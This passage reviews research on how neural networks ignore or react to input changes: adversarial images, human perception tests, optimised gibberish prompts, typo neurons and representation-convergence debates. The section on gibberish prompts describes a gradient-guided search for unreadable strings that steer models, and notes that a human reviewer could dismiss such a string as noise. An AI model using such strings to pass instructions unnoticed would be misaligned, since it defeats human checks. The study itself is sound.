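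"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" combined the first 1,000 numbers of an invertible network's output for one photo with the remaining numbers for another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photo, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in a conventional network, so the invertible design isn't the cause. The invertible network was also about as accurate as common networks of the time, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for a ResNet18.

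Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this over-invariance to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for separating the categories in its training data. Once a few features are enough to do that, the objective doesn't reward using others, even ones that people rely on. This is also consistent with the theory of natural latents, which doesn't require a system to combine all the evidence available to it.

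Some over-invariance is unavoidable in a system that reduces a large input to a small output. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a formula for how much. If an input has *d* numbers and the output responds to small changes in only *r* independent directions, small changes in the other *d* − *r* directions have no effect. They found extreme over-invariance in networks that process graphs, such as sets of linked documents, and changes to design and training only partly reduced it. But people don't recognize categories by looking at tables of graph features, so there is no clear human standard for comparison.

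In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues asked whether training a network to ignore small changes makes over-invariance worse. They looked for small changes to handwritten digits that make people see a different digit. For each image, their program found the closest example of a different digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

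When the program could change any pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of people gave the altered digit a new label in 21 of 100 cases. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of those 21 images, and a network trained to resist brightness changes of that size agreed on none. These percentages come from few images, but the pattern was the same with changes of up to 0.4, where the ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time and every network designed to be robust agreed less often.

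One network was mathematically proven to be robust on 87% of test digits, meaning that no brightness change of up to 0.4 could make it give a label other than the original. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats every change within the limit as human-invariant, and many of them weren't. A perturbation test whose items haven't been checked with people would have the same flaw, because the network would get credit for keeping the original label even when people no longer gave it.

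These results seem to conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers *more* recognisable. But a metamer has to match the network's whole pattern of activity at some stage, while an altered digit only has to get the same final answer out of ten possible ones. Adversarial training extends the region in which the answer stays the same, sometimes past the point where people see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this is not evidence about the layers before the answer. Whether a kind of training appears to make a network more human-like can therefore depend on whether the test holds the answer or the representation fixed.

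They also prove that finding a measure of distance that matches human categories is as hard as solving the whole classification task. Suppose that a distance *d* satisfies *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *d*(*x*, *y*) for every input *x*, every *x′* that people put in the same category as *x*, and every *y* that they put in a different one. Then a program that gives each new input the label of its nearest labelled example would always agree with people.

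Better training data helps somewhat. The digits in the standard collection are centred and upright, so even a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues shifted and rotated the digits during training, the networks' labels matched people's more often. But networks trained to resist large brightness changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

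### Changes that people don't entirely ignore

The reverse test relies on people to say which inputs are equivalent, but people may react slightly to changes that they seem to ignore. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this with the kind of change that researchers use to fool image networks. In one experiment, about 390 people could look at two altered copies of the same photo for as long as they liked. One copy contained a faint pattern that pushed networks towards "cat", for example, and the other contained one that pushed them towards "truck". People were then asked which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photo showed an omelette.

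People picked the copy that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the changes were at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network that wasn't used to create the patterns picked it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. People chose differently from the same pair when the question was about trucks, so they can't simply have been choosing the more distorted copy.

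People made few errors when they named the object in a single altered image. The changes are therefore human-invariant for naming, but not quite for a forced comparison. Hidden primes have a similar effect on readers, who identify the word correctly but take a few milliseconds longer. A network that switches its answer from "omelette" to "cat" still differs greatly from a person who leans towards "cat" two times in a hundred. But the pattern that misled the network also moved people's choices in the same direction, so its error is not completely unlike human perception.

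Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how closely people's judgements of adversarial images match those of networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, from 2019, reported that people could often predict what label a machine would give to strange images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, from 2020, found that this agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and fell nearly to chance when the experimenters controlled which images and answers people had to choose from. The images in the 2019 work were visibly odd, so people could guess from superficial features such as colour. That is much harder with two nearly identical copies of one photo, which makes the 2023 evidence more convincing, though the effect is much smaller.

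*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, August 2026) searches for people's own metamers. The method starts with a photo and alters it along directions that an adversarially trained ResNet50 represents. In each trial, a participant sees the photo and the altered version for 200 ms each, then sees one of them again and says which it was. The program adjusts the size of the next change based on the answers, until it finds how large a change can be before the participant notices.

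People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than to changes in features from its late layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at the early stages, whereas the 2019 and 2023 metamer experiments had suggested that it matches less well at the late stages. The two results are compatible because the new experiment finds changes that the network registers but people miss, while the earlier ones found changes that people notice but the network does not register. The new method also uses summary statistics of texture, and people judge whether two images look the same rather than what they show.

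### Prompts that people can't read

Making a metamer is harder with text than with images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make a token slightly different. Language models also almost never give two inputs exactly the same internal state, so researchers have mostly looked for prompts that lead to similar outputs. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that garbled strings can affect a model much as an ordinary request does. They measured the difference between an original prompt *x* and a replacement *z* by

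*D*(*x*, *z*) = average of [log *P*(*t* | *x*) − log *P*(*t* | *z*)],

where the average is over texts *t* that the model writes in response to *x*. It is zero if both prompts make every response equally likely. The researchers generated 100 responses to each prompt. Their program then used gradients to suggest promising token replacements and repeatedly swapped tokens to make those responses more likely.

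For a request to describe how stars form, the garbled string ended at a distance of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4 read the 100 responses and guessed a prompt that could have produced them. Its guess, a sensible question about the creation of new stars, was farther away, at 16.3. Across 100 prompts, a search that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess was 92% of the time.

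On this measure, the model treats gibberish as closer to the original than a readable question with nearly the same meaning. We would expect the opposite if it shared our concepts. But the measure is sensitive to exact wording. A question that begins with "what" may lead to a slightly different style of answer from one that begins with "describe", and small differences add up over a whole response. The program also optimised the gibberish for this measure. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the model responds to strange prompts than that it misunderstands normal ones.

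The strings also worked on other models, unlike most late-stage image metamers. Melamed and colleagues made 100 strings using the small open model Vicuna-7B and tested them on other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original request. Responses from Google's Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 strings, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna's. All these models are now far out of date.

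One reason why the strings transfer may be that they aren't complete gibberish. Many keep recognisable words from the original, such as "stars", among fragments of other languages and stray symbols. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, examined how much such strings convey. Their program searched for a string that two small models could translate back into a given passage, starting from the passage's own words in random order with exclamation marks added. They then asked other models ordinary questions about the passage. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for five models that had played no part in the search:

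| Version of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54 | 27 |
| String found by the search | 80 | 54 |

The invented facts were about things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The maths problems were a harder test, because picking out keywords isn't enough to solve them. Accuracy on the maths problems doubled, so the search clearly added something to the shuffled words.

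Removing individual tokens showed that words from the original passage generally affected the model's internal state more than the added clutter did. The internal state also moved closer to the one produced by the clean passage once the model had received the question. The models therefore seem to pick out the meaningful words and use the question to work out how those words fit together. Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they tried to exclude the original words from their strings.

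People might also be able to get information from strings that look unreadable. A reader who saw the words "sold", "geckos", "twice" and "year before" in a jumble of symbols, followed by a question about how many geckos Brandon sold, could probably guess the relationship. The scores above are only for models, so to complete the reverse test, people need to answer the same questions from the same strings. If people did as well as the models, these strings would be evidence of a shared ability to understand text despite clutter, much like the models' success with shuffled text.

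However, some of the apparent clutter does matter to models. Melamed and colleagues found that randomly replacing tokens damaged the garbled prompts more than the originals, which suggests that even fragments that look meaningless help to produce the response. This is the clearest evidence here of a difference from people, who would presumably skip those fragments. A person checking a model's input could therefore dismiss as noise a string that works as an instruction.

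Similar outputs don't show that a model processes two prompts the same way. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a 2023 analysis which found that machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often took distinct pathways through a language model's layers. A garbled prompt may match the original only at the output, whereas an image metamer matches from one stage onwards. The model could then give the right response about stars without forming the representation that the ordinary request produces.

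## Measurements of internal representations under altered text

When a model answers correctly about "liabilty", the misspelt word may produce much the same internal state as the correct one, so that whatever the model has learned about liability applies directly. Alternatively, a separate process may first correct the spelling, as a spell-checker would, and pass on the corrected word. Zhuo and colleagues saw Qwen3-30B make such corrections in its written output, where it wrote a clean copy of a noisy maths problem before solving it.

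If a separate mechanism corrects misspellings, the perturbation test mostly measures that mechanism. The model's concept of liability could be quite unlike ours, because the rest of the model would only process the corrected word. We can't determine from the model's answers alone whether correction is separate, but experiments on its internals might show this. Disabling a separate corrector should harm the model's handling of misspelt words but not ordinary text, whereas disabling machinery that also recognises ordinary words should harm both.

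Most of these experiments use transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens. A feedforward network, whose units researchers call neurons, then transforms each token's state separately.

### One language in two scripts

Karne measured how much a model's internal state changes when Serbian text switches from Cyrillic to Latin script. The study uses 30 sets of sentences, each containing an original sentence of 7 to 13 words, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Serbian text in Cyrillic, and a program converted it letter by letter into Latin script. Karne ran the sentences through five of Google's Gemma models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded the state at the last token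 in three or four layers of each. A sparse autoencoder then represented each state as a set of active features, out of 65,536 possible ones.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features active for both sentences divided by the number active for at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose that a sentence activates 15 features in Latin script and 15 in Cyrillic, and that 11 of them are the same. Then 19 different features are active in total, and the index is 11/19, or 0.58. That happens to be the average Karne found for the same sentence in two scripts:

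| Pair of sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Same paraphrase, different scripts | 0.59 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same script | 0.31 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If two sentences activate equally many features, an index of 0.58 means they share about 73% of them, and 0.28 means about 44%. So even unrelated sentences share many features, but the same sentence in two scripts shares many more. Changing the script alters the features slightly less than rewording the sentence does.

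These averages hide a large difference between small and large models:

| Pair of sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, both Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentences, both Latin | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, a sentence in Latin script shares only slightly more features with its Cyrillic version than with an unrelated Latin-script sentence, so the model barely satisfies *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *d*(*x*, *y*), where *x′* is the Cyrillic version and *y* is the unrelated sentence. The gap is wide in the largest model. Karne's claim that script matters less than wording holds clearly only in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

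Thirty sets of sentences is a small sample, all the models come from one family, and the reported checks on the translations were automatic. The model has also probably seen most of these words in both scripts, which is a bigger worry. Karne answers that an original in one script and its paraphrase in the other would rarely occur together in training, yet they still overlap by 0.47. This is a good argument that the overlap doesn't come from memorised pairs of sentences. But a model could still learn word by word that "most" and "мост" (bridge) appear in the same contexts, just as it can with "color" and "colour". English written in Cyrillic letters would be a harder test, because models have seen much less of it.

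The choice of the last token also matters, and Karne doesn't say whether the sentences end in a full stop. If they do, the measured token is identical in both scripts. That can't explain the main result, since unrelated sentences would also share the full stop and reach only 0.28. If the sentences end in a word, that word stays the same when the script changes, while a paraphrase may end in a different one. The state at the last token probably depends heavily on the last word, so the comparison would make a change of script seem to have a smaller effect than a paraphrase. Measuring at every word would avoid both problems.

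Finally, Karne compared features without changing any of them. We therefore don't know whether the model uses the shared features to understand the sentence.

### Rebuilding words from their pieces

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) traced how a model gets from unfamiliar tokens to a word. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then compared the state at the last piece with the vectors that the model uses for whole tokens. At layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, an old open model with 32 layers, the closest vector was that of the original word for more than 80% of the split words, so by then the state at a piece like "ts" mostly stood for the whole word. For 93.2% of the split words, the original word's vector was the closest in at least one layer.

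Rarer words have no token of their own to compare with. For these, the researchers copied the state at the word's last piece into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word twice. With states from the best layers, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's "inner lexicon" lacks those words, but the model might instead represent them in a form that this prompt can't reveal.

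Finding the word in the state doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also deleted the feedforward updates that carried the whole word. These updates occurred in about 5% of layers. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", deleting them cut the rate at which the whole word appeared from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates had little effect.

They then asked for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. The model was right 88% of the time, compared with 95% for unsplit names. Deleting random updates lowered its accuracy on split names to 74%, and deleting the updates that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%. This experiment comes closest to testing a concept, because the answer depends on which country the word refers to, not just on how the word is spelled.

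In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified which components of a model rebuild a word that has been split into pieces. They used activation patching, copying part of a model's activity from one run into another to see what changes. Llama 2 rebuilt "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilt "error" badly from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so any difference in the model's state at that piece must come from the first piece, through attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of a single early layer from the well-rebuilt word's run into the other word's run moved the final state an average of 53% of the way towards the well-rebuilt word. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same kind of swap moved it only about 6% of the way.

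In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the feedforward network of the same layer produced the difference instead. Attention thus brings in the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, though in some the process took up to ten layers.

The model doesn't always recover the word from its pieces. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model made almost the same predictions as for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word like "draft" or "diet". Similarity between the final states of the split and whole words predicts the model's behaviour, but far from perfectly. Busigin and Pinter ranked the split words by this similarity. In the most similar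 fifth, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the least similar fifth.

### Misspelt and scrambled words

Kaplan and colleagues misspelt words by swapping, deleting or inserting one character. The original word was the closest match for about 40% of the misspelt words at the best layer, and for 66% in at least one layer. Both figures are well below those for correctly spelt words split into several tokens, so wrong letters make words harder for the model to recognise, beyond the effect of the splitting they cause. The experiments with unfamiliar tokens also suggested this.

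*Word Form Matters* reports a similar measurement for scrambled words in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers scrambled inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They computed the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece of the scrambled word and the state for the intact word. The similarity was close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were.

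The researchers interpret 0.5 as partial recovery of the meaning, but whether this is right depends on how similar the states for two different words are. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments with Llama 2, before any patching, the state for a word such as "error" had an average similarity of about 0.43 to that of its partner, such as "poor". The models and layers differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 0.5 could still be close to no recovery. The study needed unrelated words as a baseline.

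Removing the surrounding text hardly changed these similarities, so the researchers conclude that models differ from human readers, who rely more on context when a word's form isn't enough. This conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. Llama models process text from left to right, so the text after a scrambled word can't affect the state at that word, whereas a reader can look ahead and come back. The test words also had at least ten letters, and very few words that long have anagrams, so context could do little to help identify them. Context helps much more with pairs like "form" and "from". In Sperduti and Moreo's experiment, BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word, nearly always told such pairs apart.

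Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Scramble*, argue more broadly that models' apparently human-like handling of scrambled text is really statistical and comes from their training data. That may well be true, but it doesn't distinguish models from people. Readers also learn from the text they see, which is why a noun without its capital letter slows German readers.

### Looking for a separate corrector

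In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) searched for the parts of a model that deal with typos. They asked the model to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They kept only the definitions for which the model named the right word, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, giving "a youneg s5wan".

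The typo also makes "young" two tokens instead of one, so a neuron might respond to the splitting and not to the error. To rule this out, the researchers added a version with correct spelling but the same number of tokens. They scored each neuron by

Δ = activity with typos − max(activity with clean text, activity with split text),

and called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". In the Gemma 2 models many of these were in the early layers, while in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 many were in the late layers. All the models had many in the middle.

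The researchers then switched these neurons off in Gemma 2, and separately switched off an equal number of random neurons. The table gives the percentage of words named correctly:

| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean definitions | Definitions with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | none | 100 | 86 |
| 2B | random | 98 | 87 |
| 2B | typo neurons | 84 | 73 |
| 9B | none | 100 | 93 |
| 9B | random | 99 | 96 |
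| 9B | typo neurons | 93 | 90 |
| 27B | none | 100 | 95 |
| 27B | random | 98 | 94 |
| 27B | typo neurons | 96 | 91 |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered the 2B model's score by 14 points more than switching off random neurons did, both on clean definitions and on those with a typo. The difference was 6 points on each for the 9B model, and for the 27B model it was 2 points on clean definitions and 3 on those with a typo. If these neurons only corrected typos, the losses would have appeared only on the definitions with a typo. They evidently matter just as much for ordinary text, and Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also help to process grammar and word structure in general.

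This is evidence against a separate corrector, but it isn't decisive. The method selects any neuron that is more active with typos, and Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish neurons that fix an error from neurons that the error disturbs. A small group of true correctors could be hidden among the others. Researchers could look for it by switching off smaller groups of neurons and checking whether any of them affects the model only on text with typos.

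A similar search for attention heads gave a less clear result. In the 27B model, switching off the 22 "typo heads" lowered accuracy on clean definitions to 69%, but switching off 22 random heads lowered it to 35%. The researchers conclude that in larger models, typo heads matter less than other heads. However, they ran each experiment only once, and the random set may have included one or two heads that the model can't do without.

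The experiments on split words also suggest that models process misspelt words in much the same way as correctly spelt rare words, which every model has to assemble from several tokens. Tolerance of typos may therefore be largely a by-product of a skill that models need for ordinary text. This evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, answering without long reasoning. A model that writes out a corrected text before answering adds a separate step.

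### Networks compared with human priming

Researchers can also compare a model's internal states with small delays in human reading. Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, compared 11 image networks with masked-priming data from more than 924 people, covering 420 six-letter words and 28 types of prime. For the target word DESIGN, the primes include "desgin", "desihn" and "des". They trained each network to name 1,000 printed words, then measured the cosine similarity between its internal states just before the output for the prime and for the target.

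They used Kendall's τ to compare how the network and people rank the 28 prime types. τ is the share of pairs of prime types that the network and people rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| Type of network | τ | Pairs ranked as people rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Seven convolutional networks | 0.49 to 0.71 | about 75% to 86% |
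| Four vision transformers | 0.25 to 0.38 | about 63% to 69% |

The convolutional networks were designed to recognise objects, but they matched the human priming data as well as psychologists' models of reading did, and often better. The similarity between the raw pixels of prime and target did not correlate significantly with the human data. Networks trained to recognise objects but not words matched the data much less well, so learning to read words accounts for much of the agreement.

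These figures measure the order of the effects, not their size. A network could rank all 28 types correctly and still show a tiny effect where people show a large one, and there is no agreed way to convert cosine similarity into milliseconds. Yin and colleagues did find one clear mismatch in size. Half a word, such as "des", gave readers 60% of the benefit of the whole word, but all the convolutional networks substantially underestimated this benefit.

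The networks also responded to the shapes of letters. The more alike people rated two letters, the more similar the network's states tended to be when one replaced the other (correlations of 0.31 to 0.61 for the convolutional networks). This is roughly what we would expect of a system that represents NEUTRAL more like NEVTRAL than like NEZTRAL. Kinoshita and colleagues explain that human priming carries over from small letters to capitals whether or not the two forms look alike. This experiment can't show whether the same is true of the networks, because they learned their words only in capitals.

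Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on uppercase and lowercase text and examined how they represent letters. Training on English words in Arial and Times New Roman gave 87.5% accuracy in three new fonts. This fits the idea that a system learns to ignore font when its training data varies in font.

Many units in the late layers responded to a particular letter at a particular distance from the start or end of the word. They encoded position precisely near the edges and more vaguely in the middle, using input from earlier units that responded to a letter next to a blank space. Such a code would explain why people reading whole sentences tolerate swaps inside a word better than swaps at its ends. It fits the priming data less well, since primes with swaps at the start, middle and end helped readers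 by similar amounts (29.0, 31.4 and 32.5 ms).

Agrawal and Dehaene didn't compare their networks with priming data, and cite Yin and colleagues for that comparison. They also point out that a network trained only to classify words can't reproduce how the effect of swapped letters changes with the task.

These networks had no information about what the words mean. They matched labels to pictures of words, and "design" was just one of 1,000 categories. Agreement with human priming can arise without any shared concept beyond the word's form. Overlap between scripts can too. In a network that Agrawal and Dehaene trained on English and Chinese, 84% of the units selective for English words also responded to Chinese ones, although nothing in its training indicated which words had the same meaning. Karne's result is stronger because representations overlapped much more for the same sentence across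 scripts than for unrelated sentences.

### What a causal test would require

To show that an altered word activates a shared concept, researchers need to move or remove parts of a model's internal activity and see whether its answers change to fit the word's meaning. Suppose a model reads "The auditor questioned the firm's l1ability". The experimenter copies the model's internal state at the last token of "l1ability" into the matching place in a sentence about the firm's viability. If the model then answers as though the auditor were asking what the firm might have to pay, the copied state carried the meaning of "liability". The question has to be about the word's meaning, because asking the model to repeat the word would only test whether the model had identified it. Copying the state from "v1ability" into the sentence about liability would check that the digit isn't causing the change.

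Copying the whole state isn't enough, because a model's internal state preserves its entire input. The copy may contain the misspelling itself, which later layers then correct. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test layer by layer and copy only what the altered and unaltered versions have in common.

Serbian would suit this kind of test well because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. "Most" (bridge) and "kost" (bone) differ by one letter in either script. In a sentence about a bone, an experimenter could replace the features for "kost" with those that "most" and "мост" share. If the shared features represent the meaning, the model should continue as though the sentence were about a bridge. Inserting only the features specific to Cyrillic should change the script of the continuation but not its subject.

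Removal experiments need to ask the same questions in ordinary text, correctly spelt text split into pieces, and altered text. They also need to remove many random sets of neurons or heads for comparison, because a single random set could be unrepresentative. If some part of the model matters only for altered text, it is probably a separate corrector, and the model's tolerance of typos is then weak evidence about its concepts.

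## Comparisons between models and the claim that they converge

A model may ignore the same changes as people because of something peculiar to its design. Comparing separately trained models can show whether the cause is more general. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that such models will form similar summaries of the world, and researchers can test this prediction without human participants. But most of these comparisons use unaltered inputs, and agreement on those is a poor guide to whether two models ignore the same changes.

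### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as models are trained on photos and captions rather than on the things themselves.

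Two models' internal numbers aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model places close together. For each of *n* inputs, they found its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and in model B and counted how many were the same:

overlap = average over *i* of |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

Here is an invented example with four words and *k* = 1, in which each representation is a single number:

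| Word | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B | Same neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| liability | 0 | debt | 3 | viability | no |
| debt | 1 | liability | 0 | liability | yes |
| viability | 5 | survival | 4 | liability | no |
| survival | 6 | viability | 6 | viability | yes |

Model A groups the words by meaning, while model B puts the two similarly spelled words next to each other. The overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 1/3 here, so 0.5 is only 1/6 above chance.

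The main experiment gave vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and gave language models the captions, with *k* = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. This means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours, whereas they would share 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

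They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world made up of separate events. A model in this world learns which observations tend to occur together, and the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches

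log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant.

If every event has exactly one image and one description, images co-occur exactly as often as their descriptions do. A vision model and a language model then learn the same similarities.

That condition excludes the changes this test uses. If each event has only one description, then "form" and "FORM" must describe different events, and no change of wording or spelling is safe to ignore. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect two models to ignore the same changes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when observations lose information or vary at random, and their experiments don't depend on it.

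### The dispute over the scores

Several groups re-examined the evidence in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons a large model can score too high. The first affects measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of similarities between all pairs of inputs at once and equals 1 if the sets match up to scale. CKA is well above zero even for random data when a representation has many dimensions and the sample is small. The second is that reporting the best match among all pairs of layers favors deeper models, which have more chances of a lucky match.

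Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, recompute the whole score, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the calibrated score is

*s*<sub>cal</sub> = max[(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

For example, calibration with a threshold of 0.30 reduces a raw score of 0.40 to 0.14. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

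Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much we can learn even from shared neighbours. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. The overlap fell much less between two vision models or two language models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not finer structure.

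In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. When a 10% difference in length removed about 60% of a link's weight, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. This suggests that, both locally and globally, models agree much more on which inputs are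 related than on how far apart they are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenged parts of this in October. They proved that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and found that about 88% of the links that models shared were of this kind. The global measure therefore mostly captures the same thing as the local one.

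They also showed that calibration itself can make a trend disappear. The threshold τ depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, and in some model families those scores grow with size at least as fast as the raw score does. The table shows the correlation between model size and CKA, where 1 means that larger models always score higher:

| Family of language models | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
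| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues calibrated the score at a fixed layer instead of the best one, the correlation remained positive in all four families, so it is still unclear whether models converge globally. The evidence on both sides is limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contributed only three sizes. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data, since rescaling the BLOOMZ representations differently reversed the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

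Shi and colleagues argue that overlap falls in larger collections at least partly because the neighbours being compared are closer. In their experiment, the median overlap for vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but it hardly fell for language models that differed only in their random starting point. This seems to support Koepke and colleagues more than it undermines them, because comparing closer neighbours lowers the overlap only if the models differ in the details.

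### From similarity to a shared reality

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't establish what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs cause a certain brain state, but so do horses in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. We can't determine which by knowing what causes the state, or by finding a matching state in another system.

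Altered words raise the same problem. Two models might each have a state that responds to "liability" in any font, but each state could represent legal responsibility, the printed word, or a particular sequence of letters. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state and what counts as success or failure. The causal test proposed above, which copies the state for "l1ability" into another sentence, would provide that kind of evidence.

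*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that AI models' representations resemble one another but objects that they can't converge on the events behind the data, because those events aren't a representation. This is mainly an objection to the wording. A model of how likely different events are would be a representation, and Huh and colleagues can be read as claiming only that AI models converge on a representation of that kind. Landau and Keren's objection would still apply to that weaker claim.

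### Same neighbours, different reactions

Agreement between models on ordinary inputs is also weak evidence of how they handle changes that people ignore. For example, a new model, C, puts "liability" at 0, "debt" at 2, "viability" at 8 and "survival" at 11. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in C as in model A from the table above, so their overlap is 1.

If both models are now given "liаbility" with a Cyrillic "а", A might put it 0.2 from the original and C might put it 9 away. The closest word to the altered string is still "liability" in A, but in C it is "viability", which is only 8 from the original. Model A passes the perturbation test and C fails it. The earlier comparison couldn't have revealed this, because where a model puts four words doesn't determine where it will put a fifth string. Adding this string to a collection of 1,024 items would hardly change the average either.

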